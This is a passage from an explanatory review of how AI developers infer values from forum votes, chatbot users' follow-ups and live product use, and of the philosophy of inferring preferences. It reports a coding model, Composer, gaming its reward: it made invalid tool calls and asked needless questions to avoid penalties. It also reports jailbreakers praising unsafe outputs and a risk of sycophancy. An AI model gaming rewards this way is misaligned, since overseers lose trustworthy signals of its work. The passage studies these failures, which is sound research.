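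| Subreddit | Density, without votes | Reward model trained on votes |
|---|---|---|
| r/askhistorians | 72% | 74% |
| r/askhr | 71% | 75% |
| r/asksciencefiction | 65% | 72% |
| r/asksocialscience | 64% | 80% |
| r/changemyview | 61% | 68% |
| r/askbaking | 60% | 65% |
| r/askculinary | 57% | 72% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent. Density did almost as well as votes in r/askhistorians, although that test had only 164 pairs. In r/askculinary, it was only slightly better than guessing. Density was more accurate when one comment had won by a wide margin.

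Density measures how typical a reply is, which may explain the uneven results. In a strictly moderated forum, a typical reply has already met a high standard. But cooks may give the most votes to an unusual tip, which would score low on density.

The researchers then applied the method to eating-disorder communities on Reddit, Twitter and specialist forums, and to Russian-language groups that document a conflict on the social network VK. None of these had labelled preferences. Three language models judged which replies were more relevant and sounded more like the community. They chose the new method's replies over those of an untrained model 72 to 81 per cent of the time, but over those of a model trained to imitate the community's text only 54 to 58 per cent of the time. On a sample of 200 examples, the language models' judgements matched those of the majority of human experts in 78 per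 cent of cases.

Sounding like the community doesn't make a reply good for its members. An eating-disorder forum might accept advice that keeps people ill, and a model that reproduced it well would score highly for authenticity.

The method can also fail when all the candidate replies are poor. In one example, a forum member discussed whether compounding pharmacies could safely supply semaglutide, a weight-loss drug. The method ranked a general description of the keto diet above another irrelevant reply. Both were so far from the community's real replies that their densities meant little, so training a model on that pair would teach it nothing useful.

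Gerard and Volkova warn against treating acceptance as endorsement or consent. What stays on a forum depends on its moderators, the platform's design and who chooses to take part. People who only read, or who left because they disliked the forum, have no say in what stays. A coordinated group could also flood a forum with replies to shift what counts as typical. The researchers recommend human supervision for small, polarised, fast-changing or harmful communities, and they don't consider the method ready for general use.

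### Can a description replace the votes?

All these methods need examples from the community. An easier approach would be to describe a forum to a capable language model and ask what its members will like. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 75,000 Reddit comments from 15 communities covering gaming, science, questions and answers, advice, and politics. Half the comments were labelled "valued", meaning they scored in the top 5 per cent for their community, and the rest scored in the bottom 70 per cent.

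They measured performance with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen valued comment higher than a randomly chosen other comment, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Model | What it had to go on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, a small text classifier | Thousands of labelled comments from the community | 0.74 |
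| ModernBERT | Labelled comments from all 15 communities together | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | Labelled comments, the community's description and the comment being answered | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | The community's description and the comment being answered | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | The comment to be judged | 0.58 |
| A toxicity detector | Preference for less toxic comments | 0.45 |

The trained models did better than any prompted model, although Gemma is far smaller than GPT-4o. With plain prompts, the prompted models missed more than 80 per cent of the valued comments. Asking them to reason step by step didn't help consistently.

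The researchers read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes to find out why it made them. It often rejected short jokes as low effort, penalised harmless swearing and failed to recognise a gaming community's in-jokes. It also overrated comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong, including some in r/AskHistorians. It seemed to judge comments by a general standard rather than the more specific ones that members used.

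Goyal and colleagues conclude that models need training on a community's own data, and that better prompts won't be enough. The prompts they tested gave only the subreddit's name and general description, plus, in some versions, three labelled comments or a list of ten basic human values. None included an explanation of what members tend to upvote, whereas ModernBERT learned from up to 4,000 labelled comments per community. The prompts may have fallen short because the norms are tacit and no description could capture them, but the experiment doesn't establish this because it didn't test a detailed description.

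The prompts also put the models at a disadvantage. The models had to judge whether a comment would be in the top 5 per cent, when half the comments in the test were. A model that assumed a 5 per cent rate would usually answer "low" when unsure. If it answered "high" for only 5 comments in 100, it would miss at least 90 per cent of the valued ones. The prompted models also had no answers other than "high" and "low", so they couldn't rate one comment slightly above another. Gemma had the same restriction and still scored 0.71, but it had been trained on data in which about half the comments were valued.

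Some of the missing norms are easy to put into words. The researchers described each of GPT-4o's mistakes in a sentence, and they could have added "members don't mind swearing" to a prompt. They also found that supportive, polite language was the strongest sign of a valued comment in advice communities but counted slightly against comments about gaming. The curves Park and colleagues drew for individual subreddits could be turned into similar instructions.

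The labels come from raw scores with no correction for timing, so some comments labelled "valued" may have scored well only because they were posted early. A model that reads only the text could not reliably identify these comments, so even a perfect description would leave some errors.

The comments date from May 2016 to February 2017, and members' tastes may have changed since. The prompted models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, are no longer current, so 0.62 isn't a good estimate of what prompting can achieve now. Goyal and colleagues also mention CommunityBench, a 2026 test by Jiayu Lin and Zhongyu Wei on which models consistently struggled with communities' preferences. It tests how well a model's own output suits a community, not whether the model can recognise comments that members liked.

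A fairer test would have long-standing members write a detailed guide to what their community upvotes. A current model would read the guide and estimate each recent comment's chance of a high score, and researchers would compare its estimates with a trained classifier's. If the model did about as well as the classifier, it would show that most of what the classifier had learned can be put into words. If it did worse, the norms might be tacit, or the members might just have written a poor guide.

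## How is the behaviour of chatbot users turned into training data?

Developers look for messages in which users react to a chatbot's answer, then use each reaction to work out how the answer should have been different. Chatbots also have rating buttons, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on thumbs-up clicks, but users seldom press these buttons. They write another message much more often.

Unlike an upvote, a follow-up message may include the user's reason for liking or disliking an answer. But developers have to decide whether the message is about the answer, and whether other users would want the answer changed in the same way.

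### Five kinds of reaction

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted users' reactions into five categories. The table gives an invented example of each, along with the number of real cases the researchers found. In every example, the user has asked why the Roman Republic fell, and the chatbot has explained the end of the Roman Empire instead.

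| Category | Example | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the request | "Why did Rome stop being a republic?" | 37 |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No, I meant the Republic, not the Empire." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That's wrong." | 13 |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure it fell in 476?" | 24 |
| Praise | "Thank you!" | 9 |

The cases come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations from the website that runs the Arena votes. One researcher read 300 conversations and excluded those that were offensive or not in English. Feedback appeared in 77 of the remaining 223.

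Complaints and requests for more outnumbered praise by about ten to one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that correcting a chatbot may get the user a better answer, while thanking it has little practical benefit. Many satisfied users probably just leave, so their approval never enters the data.

User feedback can be explicit, such as "that's wrong", or implicit, such as rephrasing a request. A user who says "thank you" may be judging the answer or just being polite.

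The researchers then had Mixtral, an open language model, look for feedback automatically. In the conversations they had already checked, it marked 134 passages, 58 of them correctly, and missed 43 of the 101 real cases. Some of its mistakes were debatable. One user asked how the chatbot worked, got a general answer, and then asked whether they could make one on their own computer. Mixtral treated the second question as a request for clarification, while the researchers considered it a new question.

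The method extracted about 174,000 pieces of feedback from the whole collection. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three small models on 8,448 responses that users had praised, and a human judge preferred the trained versions to the originals in 69 to 82 per cent of comparisons. But the originals had only learned to predict text, so training on almost any reasonable chatbot answers would probably have helped.

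### How common feedback is by turn

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled the follow-up messages in 74 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat. WildChat contains conversations from people who were given free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. The table shows how many of these follow-up messages contained feedback.

| User's message | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
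|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

The LMSYS figures overstate how common feedback is, because Liu and colleagues reused conversations in which the earlier study had already found feedback. The WildChat sample is also small. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to classify messages across WildChat and got lower figures. In about 36 per cent of follow-up messages, the user tried a request again and included some feedback. After the fifth turn, this rose to 83 per cent. Only 1.25 per cent of all messages were praise.

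Both studies found more feedback later in conversations. This may be partly because people who get a good answer stop writing, so a larger share of the users in long conversations are still trying to fix something.

### Why praise can be misleading

Training a chatbot to repeat the answers that users praised may be unsafe, because Liu and colleagues found that some of those answers were harmful. From each collection, they took 1,000 requests that had led to praise, 1,000 that had led to complaints and 1,000 chosen at random, and used software to measure their toxicity. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others.

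The researchers read these conversations and found that users tended to praise a chatbot for going along with an improper request. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many users were trying to "jailbreak" the model, or get it to ignore its safety limits. Some praised it to get more harmful text, whatever they thought of the answer so far.

Other praise was more useful. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were the best written on average, which may mean users were thanking the chatbot for handling a clear and difficult task. But praise is so rare that a fairly small number of jailbreakers could strongly influence a model trained on it.

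Liu and colleagues also checked whether users complained mainly because the chatbot had refused their requests. Refusals made up less than 3 per cent of responses and were about as common before praise as before complaints. Most complaints were about answers that users found unsatisfactory, so the researchers concentrated on learning from those.

### Does training on complaints help?

In one example from Liu and colleagues, a user gets a chart and then asks the chatbot to label the y-axis. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the first answer in conversations like this to address the user's follow-up. They then trained two smaller models, Vicuna and Mistral, to give the rewritten answer in response to the original request.

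GPT-4o-mini was stronger than most of the models in the original conversations, so its answers would probably have been better even if it hadn't seen the complaints. The researchers therefore also trained models on answers that it wrote from the request alone. They tested the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and more complex requests from WildBench. GPT-4 scored the answers. These are the results for training data from WildChat:

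| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers rewritten using the complaints | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Of the three kinds of training, training on the complaints gave the best results on the short questions and the worst on the longer ones, where Vicuna ended up below its starting score. Data from LMSYS-Chat-1M showed a similar pattern, except that the complaints didn't help Mistral on the short questions either.

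Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, and that training a model to guess at unspoken wishes may make it follow instructions less closely. Their training data could have this effect because it includes the original request but leaves out the complaint, so the model learns to give everyone who makes that request what one user asked for later.

### Was the judge at fault?

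Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that feedback looked unhelpful because AI judges failed to recognise the improvements. They took 1,000 real complaints and had two models revise the criticised answers, once with the complaint and once without it. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was given the complaint and judged whether each revision had addressed it.

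Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared the two revisions, this time without seeing the complaint. The researchers looked at the cases in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem.

| | Large model (Gemini 3 Flash) | Small model (Qwen3-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed the problem without feedback | 70% | 26% |
| Fixed the problem with feedback | 89% | 53% |
| Number of decisive cases | 215 | 274 |
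| Judge preferred the corrected answer | 34% | 54% |

The judge could also declare a tie, so it did not necessarily prefer the uncorrected answer in all the remaining cases. Unlike the reviser, it did not see the user's complaint. If the complaint showed that the user had meant something unusual by their question, the judge might reasonably prefer the uncorrected answer.

A more serious problem is that the decisive cases depend on an AI to decide which revisions had worked. When people checked 63 of the real examples, they agreed with the AI only weakly, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the judge's apparent errors may therefore be cases where the "corrected" answer hadn't fixed anything.

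The researchers' experiment with planted errors is more reliable because they knew what was wrong with each answer. For example, one correct answer gave a database command that deleted only inactive accounts, while the altered version would have deleted every account. Human agreement was 0.81 on these examples. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86 to 96 per cent for the large model and from 43 to 78 per cent for the small one. In the decisive cases, the judge preferred the corrected answer 55 per cent of the time for the large model and 81 per cent for the small one.

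Don-Yehiya and colleagues think models are worse at recognising a correction if they couldn't have made it themselves. To test this, they had the large model judge the small model's revisions. It preferred the corrected answer 88 per cent of the time when it could fix the error without feedback, but 72 per cent of the time when it needed feedback. Revisions made without feedback also contained more changes to style, which the judge tended to favour.

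Even vague complaints helped, though much less than corrections. In a smaller test with planted errors, the small model fixed 49 per cent of them without feedback, 60 per cent when told only that something was wrong, 66 per cent when told what the problem was, and 81 per cent when told how to fix it.

These results show that feedback can help a model revise an answer, but the researchers didn't train any models on the revisions. The losses that Liu and colleagues found on WildBench could still be real. An AI judge scored those tests too, so its bias may have contributed to the losses, but scores from the same judge improved on the short questions.

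### Learning from the next message

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, developed a method that doesn't require anyone to classify feedback or rewrite answers. It relies on the fact that a language model can often give a better answer once it has seen the user's next message. The method has five steps:

1. A user makes a request, the model answers, and the user sends a follow-up.
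2. Software gives the model the original request again, with the follow-up added as a hint about what the user will say next.
3. The software goes through the original answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and calculates how likely the model would now be to write it.
4. It compares this probability with the one the model gave the same token without the hint.
5. Training makes a token more likely if the hint raised its probability, and less likely if the hint lowered it.

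The signal for each token is:

signal = log(probability with the follow-up / probability without it)

In an example from the paper, a user asks whether water is wet and tells the model to answer YES or NO. The model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they said YES or NO only. Suppose the model gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.60, and the objection reduces this to 0.03. The signal for the comma is log(0.03 / 0.60), or about −3.0, so training discourages the model from continuing after "YES". If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.50 to 0.55, its signal is only about +0.1. The method can therefore penalise the unwanted words without penalising the correct answer.

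Follow-up messages unrelated to the answer have little effect. In another example, a user asks for a friendly email to a teammate and then asks, "What is 27*4?" Knowing that the user will ask about multiplication doesn't change how the model should write the email, so the two probabilities are almost equal. Their ratio is close to 1, and its logarithm is close to 0. But the researchers found that a change of subject sometimes produced a slightly positive signal, as if the user had mildly approved of the answer. This signal will be wrong when someone changes the subject because they have given up.

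Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the method on WildFeedback, a selection of WildChat conversations that contain signs of feedback, and on a random sample from WildChat. Each set had about 14,000 conversations. They started with Qwen3-8B, a small open model that already followed instructions well.

| Test | Before training | After WildFeedback | After random WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
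| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Maths and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Training on conversations selected for feedback produced small gains on every test. With random conversations, the gains were even smaller, and maths and coding scores fell slightly. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8 points on general requests but lost about 1 on maths and coding. Results may have varied between models because the method depends on the model's ability to understand what a user's follow-up implies about its answer.

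The method can't distinguish a sincere correction from an attempt at manipulation. If a user praises a chatbot for breaking its safety rules, the praise could make the harmful words more probable, and training would then reinforce them. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest that the hint also include principles for how the model should interpret feedback.

### Corrections for everyone and one user's taste

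In a follow-up message, a user may ask for a change that would improve the answer for everyone, or for one that reflects a personal preference. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. The request is reasonable, but a model that learned from it to give everyone vegan recipes would get worse. If the user had instead pointed out that the recipe left out the cooking time, the correction would have helped anyone who asked for the recipe.

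The researchers used Gemini 3 Flash to classify whether each piece of feedback in their collection should apply to all future users who ask the same question. It classified 47.9 per cent as applying to all such users. A human reviewer agreed with 86 per cent of a sample of its classifications. In their experiments on real complaints, the researchers used only feedback classified as applying to all such users.

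The complaint "too long" is a correction that applies to everyone if the answer repeats itself, but it may be a matter of taste if the answer is thorough and the user is in a hurry. Jin and colleagues used a language model to infer the tastes of 5,000 WildChat users from their conversations. The model classed 36 per cent as preferring concise answers, 50 per cent as preferring fuller ones, and the rest as having no clear preference. Shortening every answer because some users complained about length would therefore displease more people than it pleased. Users were less divided about tone, as 85 per cent preferred serious and formal answers and 5 per cent preferred casual ones.

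One solution is to attach a description of each person to their feedback. Jin and colleagues had a language model summarise each user's preferences from past conversations, then trained a model on preference pairs that included this summary. The preferred response was either a rewrite based on the user's complaint or, in another version, one that a reward model chose from several after reading the summary. A model trained this way can learn to give statistics to users who like evidence without learning to give them to everyone.

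Ten people compared the trained models' answers with those of the original, Llama 3.1 8B, and preferred the trained models 73 to 74 per cent of the time. They were judging on behalf of other users, who might have disagreed. The method using rewrites depended heavily on filtering. It improved results on the researchers' test of real conversations by 23 points when poor prompts and rewrites were discarded, but by only 2.5 points when everything was kept. A reward model did much of this filtering, so its scores helped determine which users' complaints were used in training.

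In *UPSHIFT*, Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026) adapt a model to one user without retraining it. They record the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it writes) for its first answer and for its revised answer after the user asks for changes. Subtracting the first set from the second gives a direction of change. The direction from one conversation might reflect a particular task rather than the user's general preferences, so they average the directions from many conversations with the same user. They then add a small amount of this average to the model's activations when it answers that user's next question. If someone has repeatedly asked for missing steps in explanations, this should make the model more likely to include them from the start.

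The researchers tested UPSHIFT on 40 simulated users based on public LinkedIn profiles. An AI judge played each user and compared answers on new topics. The best version of the method raised Qwen3-8B's rating from 1,364 to 1,605 on the Elo scale, which is also used to rank chess players. A gap of that size corresponds to winning about 80 per cent of comparisons.

Much of this improvement may not have come from personalisation. In a separate test with five of the simulated users, a user's own direction rated only 32 to 72 points higher than directions taken from other users. Most of the simulated users may have wanted similar changes, in which case UPSHIFT partly learned general corrections. Wang and colleagues also warn that real users may favour sycophancy or unjustified confidence, which the method would then increase.

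### Training a coding assistant from live use

Cursor, a program that uses AI to write and edit code, is a detailed example of training on users' behaviour in a commercial product. SpaceX had renamed it Grok Build by December 2026, according to *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026).

Cursor first tried this kind of training on Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next change and lets them accept it by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write that Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, which produced a large record of the suggestions people accepted and rejected. Cursor reports that the newly trained model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, people accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but saw fewer unwanted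 ones.

In March 2026, the company described how it had extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that it is easier to simulate a computer than the person using it, so they decided to learn from real users. Each training cycle works as follows:

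1. Cursor releases a version of Composer and collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with it.
2. Software turns people's responses into rewards. The company's measures of success include whether Composer's edits stay in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up.
3. Training adjusts the model to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. The company runs the new version through a set of tests to check that it hasn't become worse at anything important.
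5. If it passes, Cursor releases it and starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because the rewards describe the behaviour of the version that people used. If the model has changed a lot since then, the same rewards may push it too far in one direction.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With the new training, the share of edits that stayed in people's code rose by 2.28 per cent, follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13 per cent, and delays fell by 10.3 per cent. These measures are only indirect evidence of better code. A programmer may keep an edit without reading it and discover a bug a month later, and some users may have complained less because they spent less time waiting.

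Training also led Composer to exploit two flaws in the reward. The first involved tool calls, the commands a model issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer could avoid a negative reward by making an invalid call on a task it was likely to fail. Training reinforced this habit. Cursor fixed the flaw by counting invalid calls as failures.

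The second flaw made Composer ask too many questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Suppose a successful edit scored 1 point, a bad edit scored −1 and a question scored 0. An edit with a 30 per cent chance of success would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, so asking a question would score higher. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify, even when the request was clear enough. The company noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

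Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of gaming is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users trying to finish a task will object. Their argument works only if the objections affect the reward. Users who encountered a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but Cursor had discarded those examples, so their annoyance didn't affect the reward.

The company expects feedback to become rarer as coding models take on longer tasks. In early 2026, users usually responded to an edit within an hour of Composer suggesting it. If the model works unsupervised for several hours, the user will judge the finished result instead of each change. Jackson and colleagues expect that judgement to be clearer, though it will be harder to tell which of the model's many decisions the user liked.

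## Can values be worked out from behaviour alone?

Values cannot be worked out from behaviour alone. Even a complete record of someone's behaviour fits many different sets of values, because an observer can explain any choice either by what the person wanted or by how they went wrong in pursuing it. The observer therefore has to assume something about how people choose in order to infer values from votes. Votes can reveal a good deal if that assumption is sensible, but if it is wrong, the conclusions may be wrong too.

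### Four steps from a vote to a value

Suppose a member of the history forum upvotes the joke about Caesar and passes over the sourced answer. To conclude that this person values jokes more than careful history, an observer needs four premises:

1. People choose what they prefer.
2. The observer knows which options they saw.
3. Their preferences stay the same for long enough that the observer can combine choices made at different times.
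4. What they prefer is what they value.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen has criticised this kind of reasoning since the 1970s. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) points out that economists can make the first premise true by definition if they call whatever a person picks their "preference" and define the person's utility as a numerical ranking of those preferences. A selfish person, an altruist and a political militant will then all appear to be maximising their own utility, as long as each chooses consistently. But the premise no longer helps to explain why the member voted for the joke. If "prefer" keeps its ordinary meaning, the premise is a factual claim that can be false, for instance when people vote on impulse.

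The second premise often fails on forums, because people vote without reading the whole thread. Even a full list of the options may not be enough to work out what someone values. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* discusses Sen's example of a dinner guest who politely declines the last apple in a bowl but would take one if there were two. An economist who looked only at these choices would call the guest inconsistent, because the guest chose nothing over an apple and then an apple over nothing. Anyone who knows about manners can see that the guest wanted an apple both times. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms.

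The third premise is hard to check. If someone picks the joke on Monday and the sourced answer on Friday, they may be inconsistent or their tastes may have changed, and Sen notes that the time between choices makes it difficult to tell which. People also like variety, so a member who has just read five long answers may upvote a joke without preferring jokes in general.

Sen's best-known objection concerns the fourth premise. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, explain that his argument depends on distinguishing three motives: self-interest, sympathy and commitment. Someone who acts from sympathy helps others because their suffering makes the helper unhappy too. Someone who acts from commitment does what they think is right even if they would be happier doing something else. A forum member might upvote a newcomer's clumsy first post because they believe forums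 should encourage beginners. The vote expresses a value, but a language model trained on it could learn that members enjoy clumsy writing.

Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, had already argued that inferring preferences from choice assumes too little, because we have other sources of information about what people prefer, and too much, because a choice may be a compromise between several considerations. He accepts that observations could refute the claim that someone chooses consistently, so the theory can be tested, and he doesn't conclude that choices are worthless as evidence. But someone who passes every test of consistency could still be acting from any of the three motives.

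### Inferring goals with a computer

Computer scientists have a more mathematical version of the same problem. In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and the program learns to choose actions that add up to a high total. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program starts with observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

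Knowing a person's goal can be more useful than copying their behaviour. A program that imitates a driver might learn to slow down outside one school. If it inferred that the driver wants to avoid hitting children, it could also slow down beside a playground it had never seen.

Early methods looked for a reward function under which the observed behaviour was the best available choice. Most later ones assume "noisy rationality": people usually choose the better option but sometimes make random mistakes, less often when the difference between the options is large. With two options, this assumption leads to the Bradley-Terry formula, so developers who use that formula to train a reward model on preference pairs are making the same assumption.

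### Why the same votes fit opposite values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without knowing how rational a person is. They split the explanation of behaviour into two parts. One is the reward function, R, which represents what the person wants. The other is what they call a planner, p, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Together they produce the person's policy, π, which is what the person would do in every situation:

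p(R) = π

To make the problem as easy as possible, they let the observer know the whole policy, so that watching for longer would add nothing. They then proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed policy.

The table gives five explanations of a member who always upvotes jokes and never upvotes sourced answers. All five predict exactly the same votes.

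| What the member wants | How they choose | What would help them |
|---|---|---|
| Jokes | They pick what they want | More jokes |
| Careful history | They can't resist a quick laugh | Fewer jokes in the way |
| Nothing | They vote by reflex | Nothing in particular |
| To cast exactly the votes they cast | They pick what they want | Nothing, since they always succeed |
| To cast any votes but those | They always pick what they want least | Something that stops them |

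Most people would take only the first two seriously. The last three are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate explanations, which fit the behaviour perfectly but don't describe a recognisable person.

A small formula shows where the information gets lost. Suppose the chance that a member upvotes a post is:

P(upvote) = sigmoid(b × u)

Here u is how much the member values the post, and b is how closely their choices follow their values. They vote at random if b is 0, and tend to vote for what they dislike if it is negative.

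| b | u | b × u | P(upvote) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 | Mild liking, followed closely |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.88 | Strong liking, followed loosely |
| −1 | −2 | 2 | 0.88 | Strong dislike, perversely rewarded |

The votes depend only on b × u. A million votes would show very precisely that the product is 2, but not which pair of numbers produced it.

The first two rows may not matter much to a system that serves one person, because doubling all of someone's values leaves their ranking the same. They do matter when a system must weigh one person's mild preference against another's strong one. The third row is worse because it reverses the ranking.

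A ranking can also be wrong when b is always positive. Suppose the member upvotes 88 per cent of jokes, so the product is 2, and 73 per cent of sourced answers, so the product is 1. If b is the same for both, the member values jokes twice as much as sourced answers. But people can see at once whether a joke is funny, while judging an answer takes effort, so their votes might track the value of jokes much more closely. If b is 4 for jokes and 0.5 for answers, then u is 0.5 for jokes and 2 for answers, so the member values answers four times as much as jokes.

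### Does the simplest explanation win?

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this principle doesn't rule out the theory that people always do the opposite of what they want.

An explanation's complexity here is the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. In any explanation that fits the behaviour, applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than a description of the policy. The degenerate explanations need only that description and a few extra lines, such as one stating that the person wants nothing, so they are among the simplest possible.

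We can also reverse a sensible explanation of someone's behaviour. If the explanation is that they want R and pursue it in a certain way, a program can put a minus sign in front of both parts, so that they want the opposite of R and pursue it backwards. The two explanations predict the same behaviour and are almost equally long, so we can't use simplicity to decide which is right.

These results assume a programming language in which operations such as adding a minus sign are short. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest, but they would have to know that explanation first. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

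Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation would be more complex than the degenerate ones, mainly because human biases are so detailed. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include how strong this effect is for each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and the same person may change their mind. The conjecture is plausible, but the argument against Occam's razor doesn't depend on it, because the reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one.

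Choosing the wrong explanation could be harmful. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever a would-be helper does, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour makes those actions at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. This worst-case result depends on treating every reward function as possible, including absurd ones.

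### What behaviour still tells us

The theorem is about explaining behaviour, so people can still predict it. Forum operators who only need to know which of two posts will get more votes can predict that from past votes without knowing why people cast them.

A rough assumption about how people choose can also be enough to turn votes into evidence of values. If the product of b and u is 2, and we assume that b lies between 0.5 and 2, then u must lie between 1 and 4. We then know that the member likes the post, though not exactly how much. We could not have ruled out indifference or dislike from the assumption alone, without the votes.

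People make such assumptions about one another all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and matches his bet. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is acting as if his is stronger. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may be attracted to him, believe his confident manner, and want to flatter him by losing. Matching the bet fits both explanations. We could watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but that only helps if we assume she then acts on what she wants.

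Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as choosing well. Observation alone can't supply them. But people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we must share many of these assumptions. They see their result as "no reason for despair".

### Assuming that mistakes are random

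Noisy rationality is the easiest assumption to use. The observer fixes b at some positive number, such as 1, and then calculates u from the votes. This works reasonably well if people's mistakes are random, because the mistakes cancel out with enough votes.

Mistakes that always go in the same direction don't cancel out. If a member upvotes every joke on impulse and regrets it every time, a model that treats mistakes as random will estimate that the member loves jokes, with higher confidence after each vote.

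The observer could instead assume that people have a particular bias, such as giving too much weight to immediate pleasure. That can correct the error, but the observer has to know which bias people have and how it works. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a wrong model of what people want can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence. They think it may be better to start from noisy rationality and adjust the model of people's mistakes to fit the data.

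### Assuming that people are in two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, worked out what happens when a platform ignores one bias. They compare its users to a party guest who absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of crisps. A kind host might refill the bowl, thinking the guest loves crisps, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. If the guest had finished a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably be right.

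Their model divides a user into an impulsive "system 1" and a thoughtful "system 2". The user looks at a series of posts or videos. If an item appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next without thinking. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as system 2 wants more.
- W is what the user could have gained by spending the same time elsewhere.
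- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks system 1, which the researchers call "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. In the first, system 2 is still interested. This lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and the user gains v − W from each. In the second, system 2 has had enough but system 1 keeps going. This lasts for p/(1 − p) items on average, and the user loses W on each. Adding the phases together gives:

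average length of a visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average welfare from a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to visit, and stays away if it expects to lose. The table shows examples in which W is 1.

| Content | v | q | p | Items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
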